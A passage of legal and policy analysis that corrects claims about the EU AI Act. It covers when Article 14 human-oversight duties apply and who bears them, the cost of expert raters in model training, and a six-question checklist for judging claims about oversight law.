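*LAAF* (2026), an August paper proposing an accountability framework for language model applications, states that the obligations for high-risk systems listed in Annex III "have applied since 2 August 2026". In fact, they will not apply until December 2027. According to National Law Review, the regulation that postponed them appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, a few days before the old deadline. The mistake is understandable because the paper reviews literature up to March 2026, when the old date was still the law.

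*LAAF* also assigns the duties wrongly. It says that when a language model is used in a high-risk setting, the provider has the Chapter V obligations and the deployer has the high-risk obligations. In the loan example, this would give duties to the company behind the language model and to the bank, but not to the maker of the scoring product, the company that Article 14 mainly binds.

Some relevant law already applies, and National Law Review warns organisations not to see the amendments as a broad pause. The duties for general-purpose models are already in force. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in its question-and-answer page, *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, that since 2 December 2026 providers have also had to meet the transparency rules in Article 50(2) for systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text and were on the market before August.

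*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* also points to changes in liability law under the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive includes duties to disclose evidence and allows courts to presume that a product was defective where technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. A company could therefore face a claim over a defective AI product well before Article 14 applies to it.

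### Who pays for better supervision?

These mistakes also affect arguments about money. Suppose two companies train competing language models for financial work, and each needs ratings for 50,000 long analyses. Ordinary raters who spend fifteen minutes on each analysis cost €10 per analysis, or €500,000 in total. Accountants who spend a day on each cost €400, or €20 million in total. If the law required both companies to obtain ratings as good as the accountants', both would pay about the same, and neither would be at a disadvantage. Without such a law, a company that hires accountants spends €19.5 million more than a competitor that uses ordinary raters, and the competitor can put that money into a larger model or lower prices.

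The more careful company might earn some of this back by selling a better product, but its customers have much the same difficulty as the raters. A bank that compares two fluent analyses may not notice that one leaves out a debt reported on page 40, so it has little reason to pay more for the other. Companies may therefore earn the least from good supervision on the tasks where it matters most.

Companies also often have cheaper ways to reduce a risk. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on getting AI systems to follow the law, notes that changes to a model's training may cost substantially more to implement and test than written instructions to the model or filters on its inputs and outputs. A provider that must reduce a systemic risk but can choose how will naturally consider filters first.

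Anyone who mistakenly believes that Article 14 already requires better supervision in training will see no basis for a developer's complaint that it can't afford expensive methods while its competitors do without them. They may also oppose a new rule on training because it seems to duplicate Article 14. Or they may try to improve supervision in training by making Article 14 stricter, which would put the burden on the maker of a CV-screening tool instead of the company that chose the raters used in training.

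Competition is probably only part of the reason developers seem to make little use of these methods. The evidence that they work is also limited, and it is hard to tell which reason matters more. Some methods might even save money. If an AI critic let an ordinary rater find the missing debt in a minute, the company wouldn't need a day of the accountant's time and would have a commercial reason to use the critic even without a legal duty.

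A legal duty would not make competition entirely fair either. A cost of €20 million is minor for the largest developers but could ruin a small one, and an EU law would not bind companies that stay out of the EU market. A law that prescribed a particular method, such as debate, might also commit everyone to a method that later turned out not to work. These arguments about whether to have a new rule and how to write it are worth having only if people realise that the rule does not exist yet.

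### The case for one broad meaning

Some people would say this distinction is exaggerated because the two meanings describe parts of the same job. Loan officers and raters both need to recognise when an AI system is wrong, and both find it harder as the systems improve. On this view, both jobs are called oversight because they have the same aim, and separating the two meanings encourages lawyers and researchers to ignore each other's work.

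*Keeping an Eye on AI* provides the best support for a broad meaning. It divides oversight into at least three layers, which in a hospital might look like this:

- In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient.
- In systemic oversight, a system designer notices that the tool's performance is changing across many patients, and eventually retrains it.
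- In compliance oversight, a compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

Retraining is thus a normal form of intervention in this framework, and a hospital that corrected only individual reports would keep seeing the same mistakes. Baum and colleagues similarly argue that effective oversight of agents may have to include decisions people make in advance.

The Act's recitals also offer some support. Recital 27, which In Principle quotes, refers to the principles of the 2019 ethics guidelines, including human agency and oversight. It explicitly mentions models, saying that these principles should be applied, when possible, "in the design and use of AI models". On the research side, the definition of scalable oversight by Bowman and colleagues is not limited to training. LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight*, a topic page on a forum where many alignment researchers write, describes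 it both as AIs supervising each other and as a way to provide a reliable training signal.

A broad meaning of oversight can help a hospital or developer find every point at which someone could catch a mistake. It may also help researchers see that a critic built for raters could help overseers. But it is a poor guide to legal duties. A recital cannot create an obligation that the articles leave out, and an obligation that applies only "when possible" would be weak anyway. Even *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines human oversight in terms of risks in the use of an AI system for a specific task. Its systemic layer covers a designer who retrains a tool because of problems in a hospital, but not how a developer should reward answers that no rater can judge. It also separates its layers because different people do the work with different information and powers, and a law must make the same distinction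 to establish who can be fined.

### How to check a claim about oversight law

A reader can catch most of these mistakes by asking six questions. The table applies them to an invented but typical sentence: "The EU AI Act already requires AI companies to keep their most powerful models under effective human oversight."

| Question | Answer for this sentence |
|---|---|
| Which article is it about? | The sentence doesn't name one, but "effective" human oversight comes from Article 14. |
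| Who has the duty? | Providers of high-risk AI systems, not AI companies in general. Under Article 26, deployers must assign suitable overseers. |
| Does it cover systems or models? | Systems. Article 14 does not apply to a model as such, however powerful it is. |
| Does it concern training or use? | People must be able to oversee the system while it is in use. |
| Does it apply yet? | No. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. |
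| Is it binding or voluntary? | Article 14 will be binding. For the most powerful models, Article 55 is already binding, while the Code of Practice is voluntary. |

A correct version needs two sentences: "From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require providers of certain high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must already assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act does not specify how they must supervise training."
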